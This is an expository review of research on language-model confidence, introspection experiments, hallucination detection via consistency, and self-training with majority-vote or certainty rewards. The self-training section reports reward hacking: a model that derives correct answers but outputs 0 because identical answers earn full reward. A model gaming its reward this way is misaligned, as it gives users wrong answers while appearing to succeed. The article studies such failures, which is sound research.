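Much of the published testing of the newest models measures whether they abstain when they don't know an answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a benchmark for this in November 2025. A model's score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower the score. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, and that the best scored 13. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 44. An updated version in October removed questions that had become too easy, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 67.

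Fable 5.2 leads mostly because it has more knowledge. It answers 79 percent of the questions correctly, so its net score of 67 means that it answers about 12 percent incorrectly. It declines or only partly answers the other 9 percent or so. Wrong answers therefore make up more than half of the cases in which it doesn't give the right answer, a share that Artificial Analysis calls the *hallucination rate*. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4 percent. A model can have a low rate without much knowledge, since one that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third lowest rate, at 8 percent.

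A net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, on factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. These roughly cancelled out, leaving its net score about the same. Users might prefer Mythos 5.1 for such questions if they can easily check the answers, and Mythos 5 if they can't.

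These results show how a model balances answering against abstaining. A model could get good results while stating 99 percent confidence in every answer it gives.

### How users read a confident answer

Users often see no percentage and have to judge from the wording how likely an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers from language models, with explanations, and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

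The researchers then changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's confidence, which they measured from its token probabilities. An explanation might begin with a statement that the model was unsure. People's estimates came closer to the model's confidence, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This works only if the model's confidence is informative. The small on-device model stated about 99 percent confidence for nearly everything, so matching the wording to its stated confidence would make nearly every answer sound certain.

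Sánchez reports that while Claude Fable 5 was helping him write his paper, the model presented correct tables of results together with three false claims about the paper's contents, including that the paper had no test of questions requiring many steps. The true and false statements sounded equally confident. Sánchez noticed that the claims were inconsistent and checked them against the source documents. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that an answer can mix statements that deserve very different levels of confidence.

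### What a hundred marked answers can show

A user who wants to know what a model's "90 percent" means can collect answers with that rating and mark them. Suppose that 72 out of 100 are right. The true accuracy could be somewhat higher or lower, because another 100 answers would give a slightly different count. A common way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval, which Khaitan and colleagues also used. For a share *p* of *n* answers, its ends are

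(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *z* = 1.96, ranges calculated this way contain the true accuracy in about 95 percent of samples. For 72 correct answers out of 100, the range is about 62 to 80 percent. This is below 90 percent, so the model is overconfident when it states 90 percent, and its accuracy on those answers is probably roughly 70 percent.

Smaller samples give much less precise estimates. If 7 answers out of 10 are right, the plausible range for the true accuracy is 40 to 89 percent, which barely excludes 90. With 288 right out of 400, the range narrows to between 67 and 76 percent. Halving its width takes about four times as many answers. Sánchez's 123 answers from each model came from only 41 questions, and answers to the same question are not independent, so they provide less evidence than answers to 123 different questions.

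The range applies only to questions like those in the sample. Suppose a pharmacist marks 100 answers that a model stated with 90 percent confidence, 50 about drug names and 50 about doses. The model gets 47 of the names and 25 of the doses right, or 72 percent overall. A colleague who asks only about doses can expect about half of the answers stated with 90 percent confidence to be right. The pharmacist could discover this by marking the two groups separately, but would need a new sample for questions in Arabic or for the next version of the model.

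## Experiments on where a model's stated confidence comes from

Grading a model's answers can show how often it is right when it states 90 percent confidence, but not where that figure comes from. The model may be reporting an internal estimate of whether its answer is right. Or it may be guessing from how hard the question looks, as a quizmaster can guess which questions contestants will miss. Moran and Whiting's shared scale of difficulty suggests that much of the confidence models state before answering comes from this kind of guess. To find the source of the confidence models state after answering, researchers have altered the models' activations and recorded how the stated confidence changes.

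### One signal or two

Neuroscientists distinguish two accounts of confidence. On a *first-order* account, confidence is the strength of the signal that produced the answer. On a *second-order* account, it comes from a further evaluation of the answer that uses partly different information. The people who mistook an imagined grating for a real one seem to fit the first account, since the same mixture of seeing and imagining drove both their answers and their confidence.

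Suppose a model that always outputs its most probable answer is asked for the capital of Australia, and it gives Sydney a probability of 50 percent and Canberra 30 percent. A first-order system can report that it is only 50 percent sure of Sydney, but it can't conclude that Canberra is the better answer, because it used its only signal to choose Sydney. A second-order system can reach that conclusion because it has another signal for evaluating the answer. People do something similar when they struggle to recall a name, say one, and recognise that it is wrong as soon as they hear it.

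In a language model, the first-order signal is the set of token probabilities. If stated confidence is first-order, it should follow those probabilities closely.

### How confidence forms in Gemma

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied where a model's stated confidence comes from, mainly using Gemma 3 27B, a model whose activations anyone can read. They showed Gemma a trivia question with the answer it had given earlier, and asked it to choose one of ten confidence labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt always contained, in order, the question, the answer, a line break, the confidence instructions and a colon, after which Gemma wrote the label.

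Gemma processes each token in 62 successive steps, called *layers*, using information only from that token and earlier ones. The line break comes before the instructions about confidence. If the activations at the line break influence the label, Gemma must have started to evaluate the answer before it was asked to.

The first experiment used *steering*, which means adding a chosen pattern to the activations. The researchers averaged the activations for 25 answers with the highest confidence, then subtracted the average for 25 answers with the lowest. Adding this difference at the line break raised Gemma's stated confidence in other answers, and subtracting the difference lowered it. Steering at the line break worked best in layers 21 to 25, and steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

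The researchers next used *patching*. They took answers that Gemma was confident about and replaced the numbers that represent the answer's tokens, called activations, with averages, so that Gemma could no longer use the answer. Its stated confidence fell to the lowest label. They then restored the original activations at one token in one layer. This recovered about 24 percent of the lost confidence at the line break and none at the next token. In a related test, called *ablation*, they left the answer intact and replaced only the activations at the line break with an average. This partly disrupted the ratings, which suggests that Gemma normally uses the information there.

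To test whether the activations at the line break hold an evaluation of the answer or only a copy of it, the researchers swapped them between questions. When an answer that Gemma had rated highly received the activations from one it had rated low, its stated confidence fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar ratings did not produce these shifts, although they replaced the content just as thoroughly.

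Finally, they blocked information from passing between particular tokens. Stopping the colon from getting information directly from the question and answer changed about 10 percent of the ratings, no more than a control did. Stopping it from getting information from the line break changed about 21 percent, but only with a shortened set of instructions. With the full instructions, the information could apparently still reach the colon through the hundred or so tokens in between.

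Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma evaluates its answer immediately after giving it, stores the result and retrieves it when asked for its confidence. They also found that token probabilities do not fully explain this result. Six measures based on those probabilities together accounted for 10 percent of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break accounted for a further 38 percent. Interventions at the token just before the answer, where Gemma selects the answer's first word, did not affect stated confidence. Both findings favour a second-order account.

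The main results held for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. They mostly held for Magistral Small, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, but ablating the line break had no effect in that model. The researchers found information about confidence spread along its written reasoning, so the model probably had other places to get that information.

A model's stated confidence can come from a real internal evaluation and still be only a modest guide to whether its answers are right. Gemma's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.12 and separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71. The average token probability, which stated confidence largely does not reflect, separated them slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.75. For a user deciding which answers to trust, stated confidence was therefore no better than this simpler signal, even though it came from a richer evaluation.

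The experiments also do not show what the evaluation is based on. It could depend on how plausible the answer looks given the question, which another model could judge just as well from the same text. Stated confidence would then be both a readout of something inside the model and a guess from how the answer looks.

### Which mistakes the model notices

In a follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its own answers and asked whether each was correct. Gemma had answered 75.5 percent of the questions correctly. It labeled 98 percent of its right answers as correct, but also 68 percent of its wrong ones.

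Out of 1,000 answers, that means Gemma endorses about 740 right and 167 wrong ones, and rejects about 15 right and 78 wrong ones. A rejected answer is therefore wrong about five times out of six, so rejections are well worth heeding. An endorsement only raises the chance that an answer is right from 75.5 to about 82 percent.

The rejections are hard to explain on a first-order account, because Gemma had always given the answer that its token probabilities favoured. Among the wrong answers, those probabilities did not predict which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48), but its earlier stated confidence did (0.74). The activations at the line break did much better (0.96), though this figure measures how well they predict Gemma's verdict, not whether the answer is true. When Gemma then had a second try at every question, its accuracy rose to 79.2 percent.

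Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers supplied by the researchers than its own wrong answers. Its sensitivity was 1.67 for its own answers, 2.57 for plausible wrong answers from the researchers, and 5.08 for unrelated ones. Part of the reason is probably that whatever made Gemma give a wrong answer, such as a false association between two names, is still there when it checks the answer.

### Accuracy and confidence point different ways

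In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miranda Miao and Lyle Ungar examined how the activations of three models, each about a quarter of Gemma's size, reflect accuracy and stated confidence. They had each model answer every question 50 times to estimate how often it gets that question right. Then they trained a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts the share of correct answers from the activations.

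The activations at one token are a list of thousands of numbers, which give a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. The probe finds a direction in that space along which accuracy tends to rise. In Qwen 2.5 7B, position along this direction correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy. A second probe found the direction along which stated confidence rises, and the two directions were almost at right angles. The activations could therefore move a long way towards higher stated confidence without moving much towards higher accuracy.

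Miao and Ungar argue that the models have the information but don't express it. They used the first probe's estimate for each question to decide how far to steer the stated confidence up or down. On mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 0.15 to 0.04 in Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen.

The right angle is weaker evidence than it sounds. Positions along two perpendicular directions can still rise and fall together from one question to the next, as height and shoe size do on the two axes of a graph. The first probe also learned from marked answers, so it may have found signs of difficulty that the model never uses as an estimate of its own accuracy. (Other researchers look for a truth direction without an answer key, by using the consistency of a model's answers.)

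The finding does not contradict the experiments on Gemma, because Gemma rated answers it had already given, while Miao and Ungar asked for confidence when there was no answer yet to evaluate.

A probe can be better calibrated than a model's stated confidence without having any information that the stated confidence lacks. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in a model trained to forecast events. Both had an AUROC of about 0.76, but the probe's calibration error was 0.044 and that of the stated confidence was 0.093. When the model stated 93 percent, it was right 70 percent of the time. This is mostly a labelling error, which could be corrected by replacing each stated percentage with the rate at which the model is right when it states it. The probe also had an advantage because it was trained on answers already marked right or wrong.

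### Whether an outsider could do as well

If a model's confidence rests on privileged access, the model should predict its own successes better than an outside observer can. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues found a similar advantage for predicting behaviour. They fine-tuned models to predict features of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, and a model did this better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model may have worked out its reply and then identified the feature, but the second model would still have lacked that information. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the advantage was often limited to simple tasks.

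In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained two large models, Llama and Qwen, to predict whether Llama would answer exam questions correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were 77.6 percent accurate, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were 78.2 percent accurate. On its own, this comparison is weak evidence, because Llama answers about 78 percent of such questions correctly, so always predicting "right" would have scored about the same.

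Ashuach and colleagues ran a stricter test with three smaller models. They trained probes to use a model's own activations as it read a question to predict whether it would answer correctly, and other probes to make the same prediction from a different model's activations. Across all questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80 percent of the factual questions, so a probe could do well just by detecting which questions were hard for every model. When only one of the two models was right, a model's own activations predicted its success about 5 percent better than the other model's on factual questions, and no better in mathematics.

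The difference makes sense if models vary in which facts they have stored but much the same mathematics problems are hard for all of them. This experiment found a small amount of private information, at least about facts, in the models' activations and not in the text they produced.

### Asking a model whether someone has tampered with it

Other experiments on self-access ask models directly about their activations instead of their confidence. The experimenter alters the activations, so the model's report can be checked against a known change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey added a pattern associated with a concept such as bread, told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one. *Latent Introspection* (2026) puts the detection rate for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at about 20 percent. Production models never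 reported an injected thought when there was none in 100 trials.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for evidence of introspection. First, passing the test must require privileged access, not just the input. Second, the report must come from a state that represents something about another of the model's states (*second-order computation*). They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports could be very accurate without the system representing its own processing.

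This condition is stricter than what a second-order account of confidence requires. Gemma's evaluation is second-order in the weaker sense, because it is partly independent of the signal that produced the answer. To meet the stricter condition, it would have to represent something like "I guessed this", and not just that Sydney fits the question badly.

Singh and colleagues first examined an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025), who sorted sentences about everyday conduct into two groups according to a model's own activations. The model was given labeled examples and then predicted the group for new sentences, apparently by consulting its activations. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only the model's initial encoding of the words, before further processing, and it did at least as well as the model. When they made the groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning,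 the model's accuracy dropped to about what it would have got by always choosing the larger group.

Lindsey's test meets the first condition, because the injected pattern is not in the text. But a model could pass it by noticing that something is unusual without identifying the cause. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B could tell injections from normal trials, as Claude had, but they often reported an injection on the new trials too. When the models were given a third option, "the text was manipulated", Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues could not test Claude, because outsiders have no access to its activations.

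A model may answer yes to a question about its internal state only because it has become more inclined to say yes in general. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections made a small Llama model more inclined to answer yes to "Did you detect an injected thought?" and equally inclined to answer yes to "Can humans breathe underwater?"

### Replies to the critics

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the fullest reply in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which Lindsey co-wrote. Across several wordings of the question, Gemma 3 27B and a much larger Qwen model detected a moderate share of injections and gave no false reports. The researchers traced the detections in Gemma to two groups of components. One group promotes the answer "no" by default, and the other responds to many kinds of injection by suppressing the first.

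The researchers also tested whether some concepts merely push the model towards "yes". If so, injecting the difference between two concepts might trigger a detection, but injecting its exact opposite should not. Both injections triggered detections for 23 percent of the pairs drawn from easily detected concepts. Training also seems to hide part of the model's ability to detect injected concepts. When the researchers removed the component that makes Gemma refuse requests, detections rose from 11 to 64 percent, and false reports rose from 0 to 7 percent.

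This is good evidence against a general bias towards "yes". It is weaker evidence against Singh and colleagues' view, because a detector of unusual states could work in this way. Lindsey's paper itself suggests anomaly detection as a possible mechanism.

A better reply to the test with the misleading prompt is that noticing a state doesn't require knowing its cause. A person can correctly report feeling dizzy without knowing whether an ear infection or alcohol caused it. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor could be ignorant of causes too, and they conclude only that passing Lindsey's test doesn't establish introspection. They also grant that their second condition suits only one conception of introspection. On another, people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true, and Gemma's evaluation of its answers looks much more like that.

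Results from other models are mixed. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight models with up to 15 billion parameters whether their processing had been altered, and none did better than chance. Simple probes detected the alterations from the activations of the two models he checked. One model always gave the same yes-or-no reply but stated lower confidence in it when its processing had been altered. Its confidence separated altered from unaltered trials with an AUROC of 0.65, so a model's stated confidence can carry information about its internal state that its yes-or-no answer does not. Ferrara may have found no detection because his models were smaller than those of Macar and colleagues.

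Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, instead tested whether a model could identify which of nine sentences they had altered internally. OLMo 3, a 32-billion-parameter model, was right 90 percent of the time when they made the change in the first layer, but only 38 percent when they made it a few layers later. Before the model had received any training, a probe could identify the altered sentence 37 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. The alteration leaves an obvious trace, so a model can report it correctly without much access to the rest of its processing.

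### Faithful reports of mistaken states

A report can be faithful to an internal state that is wrong about the world. In the swap experiment, Gemma's stated confidence still reflected the activations at the line break, but those activations came from a different question. Miao and Ungar's steering, by contrast, overrode the confidence that the models would otherwise have stated, and the resulting numbers matched the models' accuracy much better.

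Suppose the thermometer in the sealed room sends its reading to a display in the corridor. A loose wire can make the display show the wrong number. Fixing the wire will make the display match the thermometer, but it will then show 22 °C while the room is still at 19 °C. Better introspection would be like fixing the wire. It is worth having if the thermometer is more accurate than the display, but it would not correct the misprint on the thermometer.

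False information that a model has absorbed from its training text is like the misprint. Chi and colleagues (2025), cited by Ashuach and colleagues, found that when a model answers wrongly because it has retrieved something false, its activations look the same as when it answers correctly. A model that reported those activations perfectly would therefore state high confidence in a wrong answer. Some of the wrong answers that Gemma endorsed may be of this kind, and its own report would not distinguish them from the right ones.

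## Consistency as a substitute for an answer key in language models

Without an answer key, researchers can still measure how consistent a model is. They have used consistency to flag doubtful answers, to search activations for a sign of truth and to choose which answers to reward in training. Because these checks are internal, they should catch mistakes that vary between attempts but miss those the model repeats.

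### Asking the same question ten times

*Semantic entropy* measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. *OpenHalDet* (2026), which compares methods of detecting hallucinations, describes the steps. The model answers the question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A second language model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group only if each implies the other. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" go together, but "Canberra" and "Sydney" don't. The entropy is then

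*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. OpenHalDet gives more weight to answers that the model considers more probable, while *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) simply counts them.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. The entropy of its answers is 0.90 nats. It would be 2.30 if all ten answers differed and 0 if all ten were the same, whether they were Canberra, which is correct, or Sydney, which is wrong.

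Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues brought semantic entropy to wide attention in *Nature* in 2024. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their results: the method detected confabulations, and it also worked on new questions. They used "confabulation" for a hallucination in which the wrong answer changes arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, so they did not claim to detect every mistake. The method also takes a lot of computation, although *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) matched its performance with 41 percent fewer answers on average. Semantic entropy did much worse in *BEACON* (2026), with an AUROC of 0.595, but that paper promotes a rival detector.

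### Mistakes that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted how often models repeat their mistakes. For each wrong answer, they asked the model the same question 15 more times and called the mistake *self-consistent* if all 15 answers meant the same as the first. On science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made considerably fewer inconsistent mistakes than smaller models, but as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. Self-consistent mistakes therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

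Semantic entropy distinguished right answers from varying mistakes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but the AUROC was only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent mistakes. This drop follows largely from the definition, because a mistake counts as self-consistent only if the answers agree. The AUROC can even fall below 0.5 because some right answers vary and so have higher entropy than a repeated mistake. The frequency of self-consistent mistakes is more informative. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave identical answers in ten runs for about 12 percent of its hallucinations on a reading test.

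Consulting a second model can help when taking more samples from the first can't. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same mistake on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated one. Tan and colleagues used answers marked right or wrong to train a probe that predicts mistakes from the first model's activations. When they added a probe of a second model's activations as it read the answer, the AUROC for self-consistent mistakes rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. The second model provides an external comparison in the modest sense, to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the first.

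Newer models repeat mistakes too. In September 2026, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions (*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, 2026). They dropped one question because its answer was disputed and had each model answer the other 99 three more times. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine mistakes in all three extra answers, and Claude repeated two of its eight. The true repetition rates are very uncertain because there were so few mistakes. The Wilson interval is 19 to 73 percent for DeepSeek and 7 to 59 percent for Claude.

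Agreement predicted right answers less well than the models' stated confidence did. Its AUROC was 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Claude, compared with 0.96 and 0.94 for stated confidence. Three extra answers allow only four levels of agreement, which may explain part of the gap. Stated confidence was also somewhat inconsistent, as between 4 and 9 percent of ratings crossed the 80 percent mark when the researchers reworded their request to rate the same answer.

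Sampling one model repeatedly is like Wittgenstein's example of checking a newspaper story by buying more copies of the same paper, except that the model's answers can vary. Differences between the answers show where the model is uncertain. If all the answers agree, they may be correct, or they may repeat a falsehood the model has learned thoroughly. Similarly, people in Koriat's experiments felt sure of a wrong answer when the considerations they thought of agreed.

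### Training a model to state its own agreement

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to avoid the extra computation of repeated sampling by training a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to state the result of such sampling as its confidence. He collected ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the target confidence for each question by how many answers were right, from 5 percent for none to 95 percent for all ten. His preregistered plan, which used only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, failed. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57 to 50 percent. Nearly all the targets were high, so the model could match them by always stating high confidence.

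In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli trained the model on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. The model's stated confidence was now almost always 5 or 95 percent, and its answers were right 22 percent of the time at 5 percent confidence and 77 percent of the time at 95. When he shuffled the targets among the questions, AUROC was only 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets and not from practice with the format.

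However, the improvement is weak evidence about self-agreement, because the targets were based on the number of right answers, which required an answer key. For 729 of the 2,000 questions, none of the ten answers was right. When those ten wrong answers agreed, a target based only on agreement would have been 95 percent, and the model would have learned to be confident in a wrong answer.

### A direction that obeys the rule of negation

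A clear statement and its negation can't both be true, and they can't both be false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used this rule to look for a direction in a model's activations that represents truth. Their method works as follows:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
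2. Record the model's activations for both texts. Subtract the average for all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and do the same for the "no" texts, so that the words "yes" and "no" themselves don't stand out.
3. Use a probe to turn the activations into a probability that each text is true, *p*₊ for the "yes" text and *p*₋ for the "no" text.
4. Adjust the probe to make this penalty as small as possible: (*p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

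The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. If it were the only term, a probe could avoid any penalty by giving every text a probability of 50 percent. The second term adds a penalty of 0.25 when both probabilities are 50 percent, but only 0.0025 when they are 95 and 5 percent.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method answered an average of 71.2 percent correctly, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on marked answers. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered examples in the prompt. The accuracy of the most affected model's own answers fell from 80 to 71 percent, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 80 percent.

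The penalty does not determine which end of the direction means "true", because a probe that reverses every answer gets the same score. Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling was more accurate on the test questions. That choice requires a little outside information, like the one marked question that distinguishes three good judges from three bad ones.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the rule of negation doesn't single out truth. The questions can be divided into two groups in any way, such as by whether they contain the letter *z*. If *p*₊ is 1 and *p*₋ is 0 for questions with a *z*, and the reverse for the others, the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the penalty is zero.

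The proof shows only that such probes are possible, so the researchers also tested whether the method finds them. They applied it to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, as it read film reviews. The probes distinguished positive from negative reviews well until the researchers ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy then fell to chance, and many probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. In another experiment, the prompt stated the opinion of an invented expert called Alice, and the probes learned her opinion instead of the reviewer's.

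Simpler methods that don't use the rule of negation failed in much the same way. This suggests that all of these methods find whichever feature is most prominent once the effect of the words "yes" and "no" is removed. That feature often seems to be truth or something close to it, since Burns and colleagues would not otherwise have got their results. But someone without marked answers can't tell whether this holds for a new set of questions, because what Alice believes, or what most people believe, can be as consistent as the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed sorting the activations into clusters and adjusting each cluster separately. This can remove an obvious distraction such as the added word, but it doesn't separate the truth from the beliefs of a character in the text.

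### Answers that predict one another

Later work looks for consistency across a whole set of answers. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for labels that are free of contradictions and that the model can predict from one another. In the version for large datasets, the model first labels every question, and a program repairs any contradictions. The program then divides the questions into parts. For each part, a copy of the model trains on the labels of the other parts and relabels that part. The program makes further repairs, and the cycle starts again.

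*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method and several related ones have matched the results of training on correct labels. The paper attributes their success to what the model learned from text before the search began, and therefore calls the complete procedure semi-supervised. That seems right, because many of the people who wrote the text had looked at the world, so the labels don't rest only on the model's agreement with itself. But a mistake that is common in the text could produce wrong labels that predict one another very well.

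### Rewarding the majority

Self-training changes the model to fit its own consensus. In *reinforcement learning*, a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The program can compute some of these scores, called rewards, without knowing the right answer. Under a majority-vote reward, the model might answer a mathematics problem 32 times. Each answer that matches the most common one earns one point, and the others earn nothing. A certainty reward gives more points when the model's probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens.

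The early gains can be large. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority votes to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems. At its peak, the model's accuracy on separate contest problems was about double its accuracy before training. With two of the training sets, it did about as well as a model trained with the true answers. With the third, which had 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed. The model then wrote almost random tokens followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem.

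A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 updates, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward because all its other attempts also ended in 0.

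In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether better settings would prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with one reward based on votes and four based on certainty, and nearly all the settings they tried eventually made the model worse. One certainty reward led to very short answers and two others to repetition. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates. However, it remained stable for all 600 updates when trained on 128 or fewer problems, but not when trained on 512 or more.

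The kind of reward matters too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trained five models on the questions of six tests, without the answers, and measured their accuracy at the end of a fixed number of updates. A vote reward raised accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations, and a certainty reward in only 7. The table shows the percentage of right answers in some of them:

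| Model and test | Before training | Vote reward | Certainty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 74.0 | 79.5 | collapsed |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH-500 | 40.3 | 57.4 | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AMC contest | 46.8 | 53.7 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU-Pro mathematics | 39.5 | 10.9 | 5.2 |

### Why more votes don't correct a wrong majority

A vote can go wrong because the sample was unlucky or because the model's most frequent answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues show that taking more votes reduces only the first kind of error. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one in 40 percent of its attempts. The majority of 11 attempts is right about 25 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 attempts only about 2 percent. If the model is right in 60 percent of its attempts, these figures become 75 and 98 percent. Someone who sees only the votes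 can't tell the two cases apart, because both produce a split of about 60 to 40.

He and colleagues worked out what training does to such a split. If *p* is the probability of the majority answer, the best possible response to the reward changes it to

*p*′ = *p*e^(1/β) / (*p*e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*),

where β sets how strongly the training resists changes to the model. With β = 1, a probability of 60 percent rises to 80, then 92, then 97 percent. Real updates are smaller but tend in the same direction. Whether the answer is right appears nowhere in the formula. They proved that if the majority answer never changes and each update makes it more likely, the model ends up giving it every time.

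In another experiment, a model was trained on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for certainty. On 22 of them, it only became more certain of the answer it had started with, right or wrong. On the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

### New knowledge or better use of the old

If training only reinforced the first majority on each problem, a model's single answers could never become more accurate than its initial votes. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point to an earlier experiment in which single answers did surpass the accuracy of the initial votes. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on votes also raised the accuracy of the votes from 66.4 to 85.2 percent on 500 mathematics problems.

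Wilson and colleagues' explanation is that each update combines adjustments from many problems. Suppose each problem pushes the model by one unit. Pushes in the same direction add up, so 100 of them move the model 100 units. Pushes in unrelated directions mostly cancel, so 25 wrong votes would move it about 5 units, the square root of 25, instead of the 25 units they would if they shared a direction. They found that the errors from majority votes were almost entirely unrelated from problem to problem.

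They tested the explanation by reversing some of the correct labels for answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They then compared the resulting update with the one from the correct labels, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The figure stayed at about 1 when they reversed 20 percent of the labels at random, but fell to 0.29 when they reversed the same share by a rule based on answer length. The update went wrong when the errors had a common source, as with the three judges who shared the faulty textbook.

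Next they trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 updates, once with its answers graded against majority votes and once against true answers. Before training, its majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After training with votes, its majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The model had not trained on these problems, so what it learned from other problems must have helped.

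On the full test of 500 problems, training with votes raised the accuracy of single answers by 24 points, almost as much as the 26 points from training with true answers. But it raised the accuracy of the most common answer among 64 attempts only from 74.7 to 77.2 percent, compared with 84.5 percent after training with true answers. This suggests that most of the benefit came from the model giving on its first attempt the answer it had already given most often over many attempts.

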